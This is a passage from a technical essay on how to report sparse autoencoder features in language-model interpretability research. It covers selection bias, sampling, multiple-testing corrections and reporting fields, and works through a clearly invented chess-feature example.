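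Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 hand-written concepts, each defined by eight prompts that were about it and eight that were not. Only 7 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and for one of them the matched feature never fired. With only seven concepts, this result is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 58%. The matched features' effects were also not very specific. In the median case, ablating the matched feature changed the tokens for the intended concept only 1.6 times as much as those for the other concepts, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3.

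### How effects can be picked, and what to report

Someone who shows one striking text from a pinned feature has usually chosen the prompt, the strength and the sample. If the invented chess feature produced a mention of chess in only one text out of ten, there would still be an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of 20 samples mentioned chess. Trying each of four strengths 20 times would raise the chance to almost 100%, even if the strength made no difference.

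The strength is easiest to interpret as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation. Guo and colleagues found that at one times the maximum, the gradient estimate had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, the measured response differed from the estimate by more than half its size for most features. A demonstration at five times the maximum can therefore be poor evidence about what the feature does at the strengths it normally reaches. A report should give results for every strength the researchers tried, including those at which the text became incoherent.

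Researchers should sample the prompts at random and state how many they used, because a prompt about board games could lead to chess without any intervention. They also need to run the same prompts on the unchanged model and with interventions on comparison directions. Edits of the same length along random directions test whether any change of that size would have the same effect. Pinning other features, each at its own maximum, is usually a harder test, since those features may also push the text towards a recognisable subject.

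For the invented feature, the complete result could be as short as this:

| 50 random prompts, one text each | Chess notation | Other readable text | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Chess feature at 10 (its maximum) | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Chess feature at 50 | 12 | 3 | 35 |
| Random directions, same length as 10 | 0 | 48 | 2 |
| Other features at their maximum | 1 | 43 | 6 |

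A reader can see that the feature promotes chess notation at its natural maximum and mostly breaks the text at five times that strength. With only a single text from the second row, the reader would have seen the chess notation but not the broken text.

If someone ablates a feature on 10,000 tokens and reports only the ten largest changes, those changes will look impressive for almost any feature. A fairer report gives the average change in loss and the share of tokens on which the prediction got worse, using a random sample of active tokens from each activation band. If the average is close to zero, the description can still be accurate about when the feature fires. The entry for the invented feature could then read "fires on chess notation; no measurable effect on the next token in 200 random ablations".

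## Choosing which features to show, and saying how

A feature can pass every control and still mislead readers about the dictionary it came from, because someone with thousands of features to choose from can nearly always find a few excellent ones. Whether that matters depends on what the chosen features are meant to prove.

### Existence and typicality

One good feature is enough to show that an SAE can learn a feature for DNA, however many others the researchers passed over. Bricken and colleagues use their Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew features as existence proofs of this kind, and they say they picked these four because they were easy to analyze. The four case studies don't show how many other features in the dictionary are as clean, and the paper judges the remaining features on separate evidence.

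Selection can still weaken an existence proof if there is little evidence for the chosen feature. The more features someone has searched, the stronger that evidence has to be. Five striking passages found after looking through thousands of features could easily be luck. The correlation between the Arabic feature and its proxy was measured over 40 million tokens, which is too many for luck to explain it.

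A chosen case can also illustrate a general result, as Guo and colleagues' Turkish example does. Their rule for selecting the example required the features chosen by their gradient method to do better than those chosen by the rival method, so readers can discount the example accordingly.

### The blinded study

As evidence about the typical feature, Bricken and colleagues use their blinded scoring of 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. Adam Jermyn, a coauthor, did all the scoring, and the median of 0 means he usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. The researchers consider a score above 8 quite interpretable, and call that cutoff very subjective.

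The 412 intervals come from only 162 features and neurons, about 2.5 each. He judged all the intervals of a feature against the same interpretation, so they aren't independent, and the effective sample is smaller than 412. If half of the 162 were features, any percentage calculated from those 81 would have a 95% margin of error of up to 11 percentage points.

Readers also learn little about the worst features from a median, which would still be 12 if 40% of the feature intervals had scored 0. The share of features that score above a stated cutoff is a more direct measure of whether most features are interpretable.

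With only one annotator, we can't tell how closely a second would have agreed. Blinding protects against an author's wish to favor features, but it may have been incomplete. An SAE feature is off on most text and a neuron often isn't, so an annotator who knows both could sometimes guess which he was looking at. Asking him to guess each time and reporting how often he was right would have measured this. Still, a modest bias can't explain a gap of 12 points out of 14, so the comparison with neurons is much safer than the absolute score.

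The study also counts every feature equally. Bricken and colleagues invite readers to sort the features by measures of importance, such as maximum activation and density, to see whether the important ones are harder to interpret. This seems worth checking, because Zhang and Wang later found that the features supplying the most activation are less interpretable than the rest.

### Which features count

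The dictionary in that study has 4,096 features, but Bricken and colleagues analysed 3,636 of them. They left out 168 that did not fire on any of 100 million examples, and 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties.

A density histogram of the whole dictionary helps researchers find such groups. They calculate each feature's density, take the base-10 logarithm, and count the features in each bin. The plot counts features, not tokens as an activation histogram does. The invented chess feature, with a density of 0.01%, would be at −4, and a feature that fires on one token in a million would be at −6. Features that never fire have a density of zero, which has no logarithm, so the caption has to give their number. If the very rare features form a separate hump on the left, the gap between the humps is a natural place for a cutoff. If there is no gap,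 researchers have to use their judgement. Bricken and colleagues found the plot extremely useful as a guide when training SAEs, but say there is still much about these distributions they don't understand.

Leaving features out changes the headline percentage. Suppose that 80% of the 3,636 analysed features were interpretable, or about 2,909, and that none of the excluded ones were:

| Denominator | Features | Interpretable |
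|---|---|---|
| Features analysed | 3,636 | 80% |
| Features that fired at least once | 3,928 | 74% |
| The whole dictionary | 4,096 | 71% |

All three percentages are correct. The first percentage is preferable for good reasons, since dead features contribute nothing to the rebuilt activity and very rare ones contribute almost nothing. But a reader who sees "80% of features" without the counts will probably assume it means 80% of the whole dictionary.

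The difference can be much larger. In an Anthropic research note, *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan recall that most features in very wide SAEs fell into the rare cluster. They add that these features aren't obviously interpretable and take up most of the SAE's capacity. If 60% of a dictionary were in that cluster, with none of those features interpretable, and 80% of the rest were interpretable, only 32% of the whole dictionary would be interpretable.

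The corpus also affects which features get left out. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in its larger SAEs fired no more than 200 times, including the 15% that never fired. On a version of the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, 15% fired fewer than 200 times and only 1% never fired. A rule that excludes features with fewer than about 200 activations would therefore keep 70% of the dictionary on the web text and 85% on the Pile. The size of the corpus matters too, because a feature that fires on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size, and would then look dead.

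The same dictionary can look healthy or nearly useless depending on the cutoff for how often a feature must activate. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a TopK SAE that selects an eighth of its features on every token. Over a million tokens, it selected 99.3% of its features at least once. If it used them all equally, it would select each one on 12.5% of tokens. The paper sets two "near-dead" thresholds, at a tenth and a half of that rate, and 75.4% of the features fell below the lower one, which is 1.25% of tokens. The invented chess feature would count as near-dead even if that threshold were a hundred times lower. A threshold that suits a small dictionary can exclude nearly all the specific features in a large one.

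There is reason to be careful about also dropping the features at the other end of the histogram, which fire on a large share of tokens and are often hard to describe. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* traces these features to a particular part of the model's activity and finds that they tend to come in pairs with opposite directions, which suggests that they reflect something in the model. Because they fire so often, excluding them could raise the interpretable share while making the analysis cover less of what the SAE does.

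### How much a random sample can establish

Once the pool is fixed, a random sample gives an estimate for the whole pool, with an error that is easy to calculate. Suppose someone draws 50 features at random and judges 40 of them interpretable. The sample share p is 80%. The Wilson interval, which behaves better than the usual "plus or minus" formula in small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

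With n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 67% to 89%. It is safe to conclude that most features in this pool are interpretable, but four fifths is only a rough estimate. Judging 200 features and finding 160 interpretable would narrow the interval to between 74% and 85%. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so a random sample of 50 features gives about as precise an estimate for a dictionary of a million features as for one of 4,000.

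The interval accounts only for chance in which features were sampled. If a stricter annotator would have accepted 30 of the same 50 features, that difference is an additional source of uncertainty.

Recent papers show how much the share of features that count as interpretable depends on the cutoff. For their opening figure, Paulo and colleagues chose a sentence, picked four tokens in it, and randomly selected features that were active there. They print eight features with detection and fuzzing scores between 0.56 and 0.95. Five of the eight score at least 0.70 on both measures, and three score above 0.80 on both. The figure is an honest display, but it is nearly useless for estimating the interpretable share, because five successes out of eight are compatible with a true share anywhere from 31% to 86%.

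Paulo and Belrose's intruder test covers a larger set, of 105 features. A third of them score above 80% and six sevenths score at least 30%, so the share counted as interpretable depends heavily on the cutoff. *ScopeSAE*, Heap and colleagues, and van der Ben and colleagues also drew features at random for scoring, and calculating a share from such scores would also require a cutoff. It is best to publish all the scores, or at least the share above several cutoffs.

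### Searching a large dictionary

Suppose that 1% of features would look striking by chance, for example because the passages shown all happen to share a topic. An SAE with 16,384 features would then contain about 164 of these, and someone who browsed only 300 features would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A paper could fill all its figures with such features without stating anything false about the passages.

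The share of striking features that are accidents depends on how many real ones there are. Suppose that 5% of the dictionary, or 819 features, have the property being sought, and that the search catches 80% of them. It finds about 655 real cases and 156 accidents, so 19% of the results are false. If only 0.5% of the dictionary has the property, the same search finds about 66 real cases and 163 accidents, so 71% of the results are false. A rare property therefore needs a stricter test than a common one.

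Ranking features by a formula can make the selection worse, because the formula may favour strange features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAEs for two small Pythia models. Ranking the features by how often they fire returned ones that are always on, and every feature ranked as "most interpretable" had "the" as its top token.

A more sophisticated formula in the same paper compares how common a token is when the feature fires with how common it is overall:

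ratio = P(token | feature fires) / P(token)

This measure of specificity is unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose the corpus has N tokens, the token occurs c times, and the feature fires F times, including on all c occurrences. The ratio is (c/F) / (c/N), which simplifies to N/F and so doesn't depend on c. In a corpus of a million tokens, a feature that fires ten times, on ten different words that each occur only once, gets a ratio of 100,000 for every word. It would get the same ratio if all ten activations were on a single word that occurred ten times. The less often a feature fires, the higher its ratio can be, so features with almost no evidence behind them can fill the top of the ranking.

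#### Rules, seeds and separate data

The simplest protection is to write down a selection rule that someone else could carry out, before anyone looks at the features. For example, the rule could be "Sort the 3,636 features by number, draw 20 with seed 0, and show all 20" rather than "Show 20 interesting features". The selection doesn't have to be random. "Show the ten features with the highest activation on this sentence" is also a fixed rule, though it answers a different question.

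Researchers who need to search for features can find candidates on a discovery set and report results only from a separate test set. If each of the 164 accidents had a 1% chance of looking striking again on new text, only one or two would. But splitting the data only helps with features that looked striking by chance. A feature that fires on "the" everywhere will do so in both sets, and a bad ranking formula will favour it in both. The split should also keep whole documents together, because a second excerpt from the same annotated chess game adds little new evidence.

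*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* splits 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for scoring features and 20% for the final test, so that no feature is judged on the data used to select it. It presents this split as one of several changes to its design, and for others it describes the earlier version, so readers can see that the final design wasn't the first one tried. For instance, it first defined a feature's concept as the token on which the feature fired, and later as the next token.

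*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applies the same principle to a model trained on physics data. It ranks features by their association with a concept on one set of data, re-tests them on an independent set, and fixes the rules for discovery, testing and controls. A feature is a "candidate" after the ranking, "validated" after it passes the re-test and a comparison with matched controls, and "causal" only if interventions also work. Using a different word for each stage is an easy way to avoid reporting a candidate as a finding in the abstract. Guo and colleagues likewise used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for every gradient, intervention and estimate.

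#### Correcting for many tests

A statistical correction limits how many features are selected because of chance results. A feature's p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the feature had no real connection to the concept. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold for p-values by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, each p-value would have to be below about 0.000003. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it also misses many features that do have a connection to the concept.

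The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false finds among all the finds. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k·q / m

where q is the acceptable rate. The first k features count as discoveries. With 16,384 features and q = 10%, a list of 100 discoveries requires the hundredth p-value to be below 0.0006. Guo and colleagues used this procedure within each task when they turned the rival method's scores into a selection of features.

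*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that reading examples, scoring descriptions, intervening on features and correlating them with labels can each provide evidence about one feature, but that none of these methods limits the share of false finds when researchers test thousands. The paper instead uses knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of features' activations. Each copy keeps the original's correlations with the other features but has no link of its own to the label. If a feature predicts the label no better than its copy does, the researcher drops it. With a target of 10% false finds, this method selected 129 of 512 candidates, so we would expect about 13 of the 129 to be false at that rate.

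All of these corrections depend on counting every test that was run. Someone who tries four corpora, three ranking formulas and two layers has searched 24 combinations, so correcting only for the features in the final combination accounts for one twenty-fourth of the search.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers also select results when they decide whether to continue a test based on what it has shown so far. Suppose someone ablates a feature on 100 tokens, checks whether the effect is significant at the 5% level, and adds another 100 tokens if it isn't. If they check up to ten times, a feature with no effect has about a 19% chance of looking significant at some point, even though each check is an ordinary 5% test.

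Anytime-valid tests allow this kind of checking. Their central tool is the e-process, which *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) explains in the context of private data. An e-process works like a gambler's capital, starting at 1, in a game that is fair if the feature has no effect. In that case, the expected capital is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence of an effect at the 5% level, regardless of when someone chose to look. A second researcher can continue the experiment on new data and multiply the two results.

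Suppose that if the invented chess feature had no real effect, ablating it would be equally likely to make a prediction better or worse. We start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 each time the ablation makes the prediction worse, and by 0.5 each time it doesn't. If the feature has no effect, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Eight ablations in a row that made the prediction worse would raise the capital to 25.6, past the threshold of 20.

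In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera (2026) builds an e-process for each candidate feature from pairs of runs with and without an ablation. Khera then controls the false discovery rate across features with a procedure called e-BH, which sorts the K final values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at least K/(kα). e-BH is valid under any dependence between features, which is useful because features in a dictionary often fire together.

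Khera tested 89 candidates in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. At a rate of 5%, the procedure selected six. For six discoveries among 89 candidates, each value has to reach 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. In the simple chess game, that would take 15 harmful ablations in a row instead of eight. Knockoffs based on a Gaussian (bell-curve) model of the activations selected none on the same data. That may be partly because a bell curve is a poor model for activations that are mostly zero, so the result doesn't show that knockoffs fail in general. Knockoffs also test for an association, while Khera's procedure tests for an effect of ablation.

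On artificial data with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs, and it found features in proportion to the size of their effects. It will therefore tend to miss real but weak ones, so a feature's absence from the list of six isn't good evidence that it does nothing. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. This is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if we knew how many of the 83 candidates that failed also had such interpretations. The test also doesn't check whether a description is accurate, and Guo and colleagues point out that validation by ablation alone leaves the effects of other interventions, such as steering, untested.

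A report may need a margin of error as well as a verdict. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides margins that survive repeated checking, for any intervention score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the average score has a margin at confidence level 1 − δ of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Asiaee replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to allow a check after every test. These smaller allowances add up to δ over all possible n, so the total risk of error stays the same. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin more than doubles, from 4.3 to 9.5 percentage points. Asiaee also gives a betting-based version that adapts to how much the scores vary. In his experiments, it reached the same certainty with 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

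Asiaee also asks researchers to name the population of inputs and interventions that the average covers, since changing it changes the claim. Once they have named it, they can over-sample cases where they suspect a problem and correct the average with importance weights, which make a case count for less the more it was over-sampled. A report on the invented chess feature could test many product codes, where the description is likely to fail, and still give a fair average for ordinary text.

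Anytime-valid methods protect against stopping early but not against other forms of selection. If someone picked the 89 candidates from a larger dictionary by looking at the same ablation results, the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

### Is showing selected features a bad habit?

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) review over 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and argue that the status quo in interpretability research is "largely unproductive". They want future work to emphasise diagnostics, debugging, adversaries and benchmarks, so that the tools become useful to engineers. They also warn that every method that characterises neurons by the data they respond to is limited by the diversity of the dataset and the quality of its labels.

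This is a serious objection to papers that rely on featured cases. A benchmark fixes its cases before anyone runs the method, so it counts the method's failures, while a gallery of chosen features leaves them out. An engineer looking for a fault in a model can't choose one that happens to have a clean feature, and a gallery doesn't show how often the method would help. The earlier survey predates the first large SAE studies of language models, but the problem persists. In their 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues still include a category for claims about controlling a model that rest on a few selected successes, and they grade that evidence as weak.

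Manual scoring is labour-intensive, which is why Bricken and colleagues say their sample is small. But a small sample can still be random, since 20 random features take about as long to read as 20 chosen ones. There is a stronger case for choosing features for detailed case studies. A proxy for Arabic script takes an afternoon to build and a proxy for fantasy games might be impossible, so a random choice could leave researchers with features they can't test. It would then be reasonable to pick a few features for close study and read a random sample more briefly, as Bricken and colleagues did.

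Another reply is that exploratory research has to follow what looks interesting. Researchers wouldn't have found a feature for base64 digits by looking only at a random sample of ten. Lamsiyah and colleagues agree that a reusable vocabulary of features can support exploration beyond a predefined prediction task. This is a good defence of searching, but not of reporting the search as if it had been a test. Researchers can easily call the result a candidate until it has passed a test on separate data.

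Researchers can also publish all their features and let readers check them. Bricken and colleagues provide a browser with examples and output effects for all the features from 90 dictionaries, and readers can sort by "random" to get an unbiased sample. This makes false claims about the typical feature much easier to detect. If 80% of a paper's features really were interpretable, as it claimed, a sceptic using the same standard would have about a one in 10,000 chance of finding 8 or fewer interpretable features in a random sample of 20. But most readers will look only at the figures in the paper, so a browser works best alongside a random sample that the researchers have already judged. Researchers should also say whether the browser's random sort includes the features that the paper's percentages leave out.

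### Sentences that disclose the choice

A single sentence can usually tell readers how someone chose the features. These invented examples differ mainly in whether another researcher could repeat the choice:

| Sentence | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "We show some example features." | Nothing about the choice |
| "We show representative features." | The writer believes that they are typical, but gives no reason |
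| "We show randomly selected features." | The choice was probably fair, but the pool and the number of draws are unknown |
| "We chose these features because their contexts are easy to test automatically." | They can prove existence but not typicality |
| "We drew 20 of the 3,636 features that passed our density filter, using seed 0, and show all 20." | They estimate the typical feature in a known pool |

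"Representative" is probably the most harmful word here, because it sounds like a description of the figure but is a claim about the whole dictionary.

The caption to Paulo and colleagues' opening figure is better than most because it says that the features "had high activation, but were not cherry-picked based on explanations or scores". The printed scores support this, since someone who wanted to impress readers wouldn't have included a feature with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. They also disclose one filter, high activation, but not how high it had to be. The caption would be more complete with the random seed, the rule for picking the four tokens, and the number of sentences they tried.

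Choosing features that are active on a token also favours those that fire often, which readers may not notice. Suppose that half of a dictionary's features fire on 0.1% of tokens and the other half on 0.001%. If someone picks a random token and then a random feature active on it, 99% of the picks will come from the first half. The resulting display fairly represents the features active in ordinary text, but it underrepresents the dictionary's rarer features. A paper could prevent the confusion by saying "We sampled active features, so common features appear more often."

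The disclosure for a feature found by searching should include the size of the search and a result from data the search didn't use. The entry for the invented chess feature could read: "We searched the top examples of all 16,384 features for chess terms, found 12 matches, and chose the one with the highest precision. On separate test documents, its precision was 43%."

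## A complete feature report, field by field

A complete report can start from the fields on public feature pages, which record a good deal about the corpus, the description and the activations. It can then add fields that those pages lack for the size of the search behind the feature and the reason someone chose to present it.

### What a Neuronpedia page records

Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other directions. According to its user guide, Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, each feature has an ID that combines the model, the SAE and the feature's number. Visitors can run a feature on their own text, vote on its descriptions, add new ones and leave comments. On Neuronpedia, the page for one GPT-2 small feature has these entries, among others:

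| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature | Number 4500 in an SAE on the activity entering layer 2 |
| Description by GPT-3.5 Turbo | "instances of the word 'curve' being mentioned" |
| Description by GPT-4o-mini | "phrases and terms associated with 'curve.'" |
| Text behind the page | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, from OpenWebText |
| SAE | 24,576 features, ReLU, with OpenWebText as training text |
| Density | 0.008% |
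| Most promoted tokens | "curves" (1.18), "curve" (1.13), "balls" (1.11) |

The prompts contain about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 250 of them. The feature promotes "balls" almost as strongly as "curve", presumably because it helps the model write "curveballs". Neither description mentions this effect. The descriptions also differ in breadth, since "a bend in the graph" might fit the GPT-4o-mini description but not the GPT-3.5 Turbo one. No score on the page helps a reader choose between them.

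Other pages from 2026 are harder to use. For one feature of Gemma 3 12B, Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.000% over 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens, or about 100 million tokens. Because the density is rounded, the feature could have been active on anywhere from zero to about 500 of them. One of its two descriptions lists words used in drawing charts ("axis, index, xticks, xlim, bar"), while the other is about rare or long words in general. If the page gave the number of active tokens, readers would at least know how much evidence there could be for either description.

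A short description can also leave unclear whether it refers to what the feature fires on or what it promotes. Neuronpedia describes one feature of Gemma 2 2B as "weighted", but "weighted" is the token the feature suppresses most, and the tokens it promotes most are old spellings such as "myſelf". Logit effects are only a rough guide for a feature in the model's first layer, but someone who amplified this one to get text about weighting could easily get the opposite effect. Another Neuronpedia page describes a feature as numerical data about statistics and measurements, although the tokens it promotes include "later", "whose" and "founded". Separate "fires on" and "promotes" fields would make both entries clearer.

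Even the SAE's identity can be unclear. For a feature about curves in Gemma 2 2B, the source name on Neuronpedia contains "Matryoshka", the file path contains "standard", and the architecture field contains "jumprelu". These labels may be compatible, but a reader can't determine the training method from them. The same page uses 128-token prompts for an SAE with a context size of 1,024, which matters because Paulo and colleagues found that shorter passages left more features inactive. Three of the six feature pages discussed in this section have no SAE configuration. One of them, a Neuronpedia page for a Llama 3.1 8B feature, also has no scores.

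### How the site documents descriptions and scores

Neuronpedia documents its description methods on separate pages, which is a good way to record details without repeating them for every feature. The page for *np_max-act-logits* gives the method's author, links to the code and lists the explainer model's inputs: 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the most activating token, and the ten most promoted tokens.

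The page also lists recent results, which show why a report should name the explainer model as well as the method. For one Gemma 2 2B feature, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced "con" and GPT-4.1 nano produced "science/tech". The passage displayed with both contains "non-consecutively" and comes from a scientific study, so each description matches something in the text. Another entry begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms", which looks like the explainer model's intermediate notes rather than a finished description. Someone should read each description before it is published, or the report should mark it as unread.

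Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula for fuzzing scores and the main settings: ten passages from each of ten activation quantiles, 100 inactive passages, and a temperature of 0.7, which makes the scoring model's answers partly random. It gives no seed or margin of error. If the scoring model were right on 80% of both kinds of passage, the score would be 0.80, with a 95% margin of about 0.055 from the choice of passages alone.

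Neuronpedia's version of fuzzing puts the wrong markings in inactive passages, whereas EleutherAI's 2024 version put them in activating ones. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, a scoring model given only the description "text about machine learning" could do well on Neuronpedia's version by recognising the topic, but in EleutherAI's version it couldn't tell which tokens should be marked. A report that gives only "fuzzing: 0.80" doesn't show which mistakes the test could catch.

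### What Anthropic's browser adds

The browser that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper identifies each feature by a short code. In "A/1/3450", A is the language model, 1 is the SAE training run and 3450 is the feature. A separate table gives the settings of every run.

For each feature, the browser shows examples by activation interval, effects on the logits, and the results of ablations. Coloured underlines mark the tokens that the model predicted better or worse because of the feature, so readers can see when the feature fires and check its effect in the same passages. The researchers also provide pages for neurons and for features from the shuffled model, with automated scores, as a control. Another view shows every active feature on each token of 25 texts, which is a useful addition to a gallery of selected features because it includes ones that nobody picked for their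 clarity.

The reason for choosing the Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew features is in the paper, so someone who follows a link straight to one feature won't see it. Adding a sentence to each feature's page would fix this.

### Facts that nobody can recover later

Existing pages are most complete on the facts that are easiest to recompute. If a page identifies the SAE and the corpus, another researcher can recompute the density, the histogram and the most promoted tokens. But unless the page's author records it, other researchers can't work out why the author chose the feature, how many others the author looked at, which descriptions were rejected, or which tests failed.

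Two recent formats show the same gap. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* specifies the file that researchers can use to upload their own features. van der Ben and colleagues proposed their five-field checklist in 2026 for scoring descriptions. The table compares both with an ordinary Neuronpedia page:

| Fact | Feature page | Upload file | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
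| Identity | Model, SAE and feature | Feature number | No |
| Corpus and its size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explainer model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Density | Yes, after rounding | No | No |
| Sampling of examples | Partly | Names of the intervals | Yes |
| Random seed | No | No | No |
| Stability of the score | No | No | Yes |
| Reason for choosing the feature | No | No | No |
| Failed tests | No | No | No |

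The checklist is narrower than a full feature report because it is meant to make scores comparable between papers. Its advantage is that van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores vary with the items it covers, whereas the case for several other fields in the full report rests on argument and simple arithmetic.

The upload file requires only a feature number and examples grouped by quantile. A feature's label goes in a different file that describes an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. That file has optional fields for the graph's creator, the software version and the time of creation, but no field for who wrote a label. The published schema doesn't forbid extra fields, so researchers could already add a seed or a selection rule to the feature file, although Neuronpedia might not display it.

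It is also practical for a report to show uncertainty. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a viewer for data in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Badges in the viewer show whether a group of features tends to fire on one kind of answer. The badges use a 95% confidence interval to reduce the risk of overclaiming from small samples, and readers can hover over a badge to see the counts.

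### The full report

This is a long form for an appendix, filled in for the chess feature. The feature and all its details are invented. Details marked with a dagger (†) appear here for the first time, and the others match the earlier examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and version | demo-1b@12-res-16k:7203†. ReLU SAE with 16,384 features, on the activity leaving layer 12†. Weights of 3 March 2026†. Decoder vectors have length 1†. |
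| Corpus | 100 million tokens of web text†, in passages of 1,024 tokens† |
| Selection | We searched the top examples of all 16,384 features for chess terms, found 12 matches and chose the most precise. The search used different documents from this corpus. |
| Description | Fires on: chess notation. Promotes: names of squares, such as "e5"†. |
| Author | Explainer model E, version 2†, from 40 passages across the activation range†. One researcher edited the wording†. |
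| Confidence | Above an activation of 5, 49 of 50 unseen active tokens fit. |
| Rejected descriptions | "Chess": 50% precision, 10% sensitivity. "Capture move in chess notation": 12% precision, 60% sensitivity. |
| Density | 0.01% (10,000 active tokens). Highest activation: 10. |
| Precision | 43% of active tokens are chess notation: 20% at activations of 0 to 1, 70% at 1 to 5, and 98% at 5 to 10. |
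| Sensitivity | The feature is active on 54% of 8,000 chess-notation tokens. |
| Proxy | A pattern-matcher for chess notation. It agreed with a human reader on 147 of 150 tokens†. |
| Histogram | 40 bins of width 0.25†. Logarithmic counts, starting at 1†, with the share of chess in a separate panel†. Omits the 99.99% of tokens at zero. |
| Examples | Ten random active tokens from each of the three activation bands, seed 0†, with 24 tokens of text before and 7 after†. The 30 examples come from 28 documents†. |
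| Negatives | 100 random inactive passages per draw†, plus 50 near misses: 25 with the same tokens in other contexts† and 25 that activate similar features† |
| Score | Detection: mean AUC of 0.72 over five draws, ranging from 0.705 to 0.735†. The scoring model accepted 223 of 500 active passages and 3 of 500 inactive ones†. |
| Scoring pipeline | Scoring model S, version 1†. Each draw has ten active passages from each activation decile†. The explainer saw none of the test passages†. |
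| Controls | The same search over 16,384 random directions, each active on 0.01% of tokens, found two matches, with precisions of 11% and 4%†. A lookup table that ignores context has a correlation of 0.31 with the activations†, compared with 0.55 for the chess label. |
| Effect of pinning | Chess notation in 29 of 50 texts at an activation of 10, and in none of 50 without intervention. At 50, chess notation in 12 texts and broken text in 35. |
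| Effect of ablation | No measurable effect on the next token in 200 random ablations |
| Known exceptions | Of 50 random active tokens, 6 were product codes, 4 were other text about chess†, and 19 had no visible pattern†. |
| Similar features | Feature B fires on move numbers, and feature C on moves quoted in commentary. |
| Failed tests | The scoring model accepted 9 of the 50 near misses†. The feature was active on only 3 of 20 moves in German notation†. |
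| Full data | A public repository with all active tokens and their activations, the prompts, the scoring model's answers and the code† |

The modest detection score of 0.72 is what we would expect from the feature's precision, because the active test passages come from the whole activation range and most of the weak ones aren't chess. If the test had used only activations above 5, and the scoring model had accepted 98% of those passages, the score would have been about 0.99. If the report didn't describe the scoring pipeline, a reader could think the higher score meant a much better feature, when only the sampling had changed.

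Failed tests are also worth reporting because they can show how to improve a description. The feature is active on 54% of chess notation overall but only 15% of the moves in the failed German test, so "English chess notation" may be a better description.

The "Full data" field doesn't require new infrastructure for every paper. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, anyone can retrieve its data through a public interface, and complete downloads exist for some SAEs. Because the descriptions and layout of a live page can change, the report should include a dated copy or a version number with the link.

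### The short form

A figure caption has room for only a few of these fields. For the invented feature, it could read:

> Invented feature demo-1b@12-res-16k:7203 fires on chess notation. Of its 10,000 active tokens in 100 million tokens of web text, 43% fit this description, as do 98% of those with an activation above 5. The feature is active on 54% of chess notation. We show ten random active tokens from each of three activation bands (seed 0). We searched 16,384 features, found 12 matches and chose the most precise, then measured its precision on separate documents. The appendix gives the full report.

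The caption omits the automated score because readers can answer their likely questions more directly from precision and sensitivity. If the figure showed the score, the caption would also need the scoring method, the number of draws and the range. If it showed text generated with the feature pinned, the caption would need the pinned activation value and the number of texts that contained chess, here 29 of 50.

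### What an exploratory note can leave out

An exploratory note can leave out sensitivity, the automated score, the controls, the effects, the histogram and the comparison with similar features, as long as it makes no claim that depends on them. Someone sharing an early observation shouldn't have to run five scoring draws first. But a claim such as "this feature makes the model write chess moves" needs an intervention to support it, even in a two-line post.

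Some fields should always stay: the feature's identity, the corpus, how the writer found the feature, how they drew the examples, and whether anyone has tested the description. Any failed test also belongs in the note, because leaving it out saves one line and may cost the next researcher a day. For the invented feature, this would be enough:

> Candidate feature demo-1b@12-res-16k:7203 may fire on chess notation. We searched the top examples of 16,384 features for chess terms, and this was one of 12 matches. We have read only the 20 passages that activate it most strongly in 10 million tokens of web text, and we have not tested the description.

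A reader of this note knows that the evidence is thin, and can find the feature and test it. Precision is the most useful field to add next, because someone can estimate it by reading a few dozen randomly chosen tokens on which the feature is active.

### Reports for millions of features

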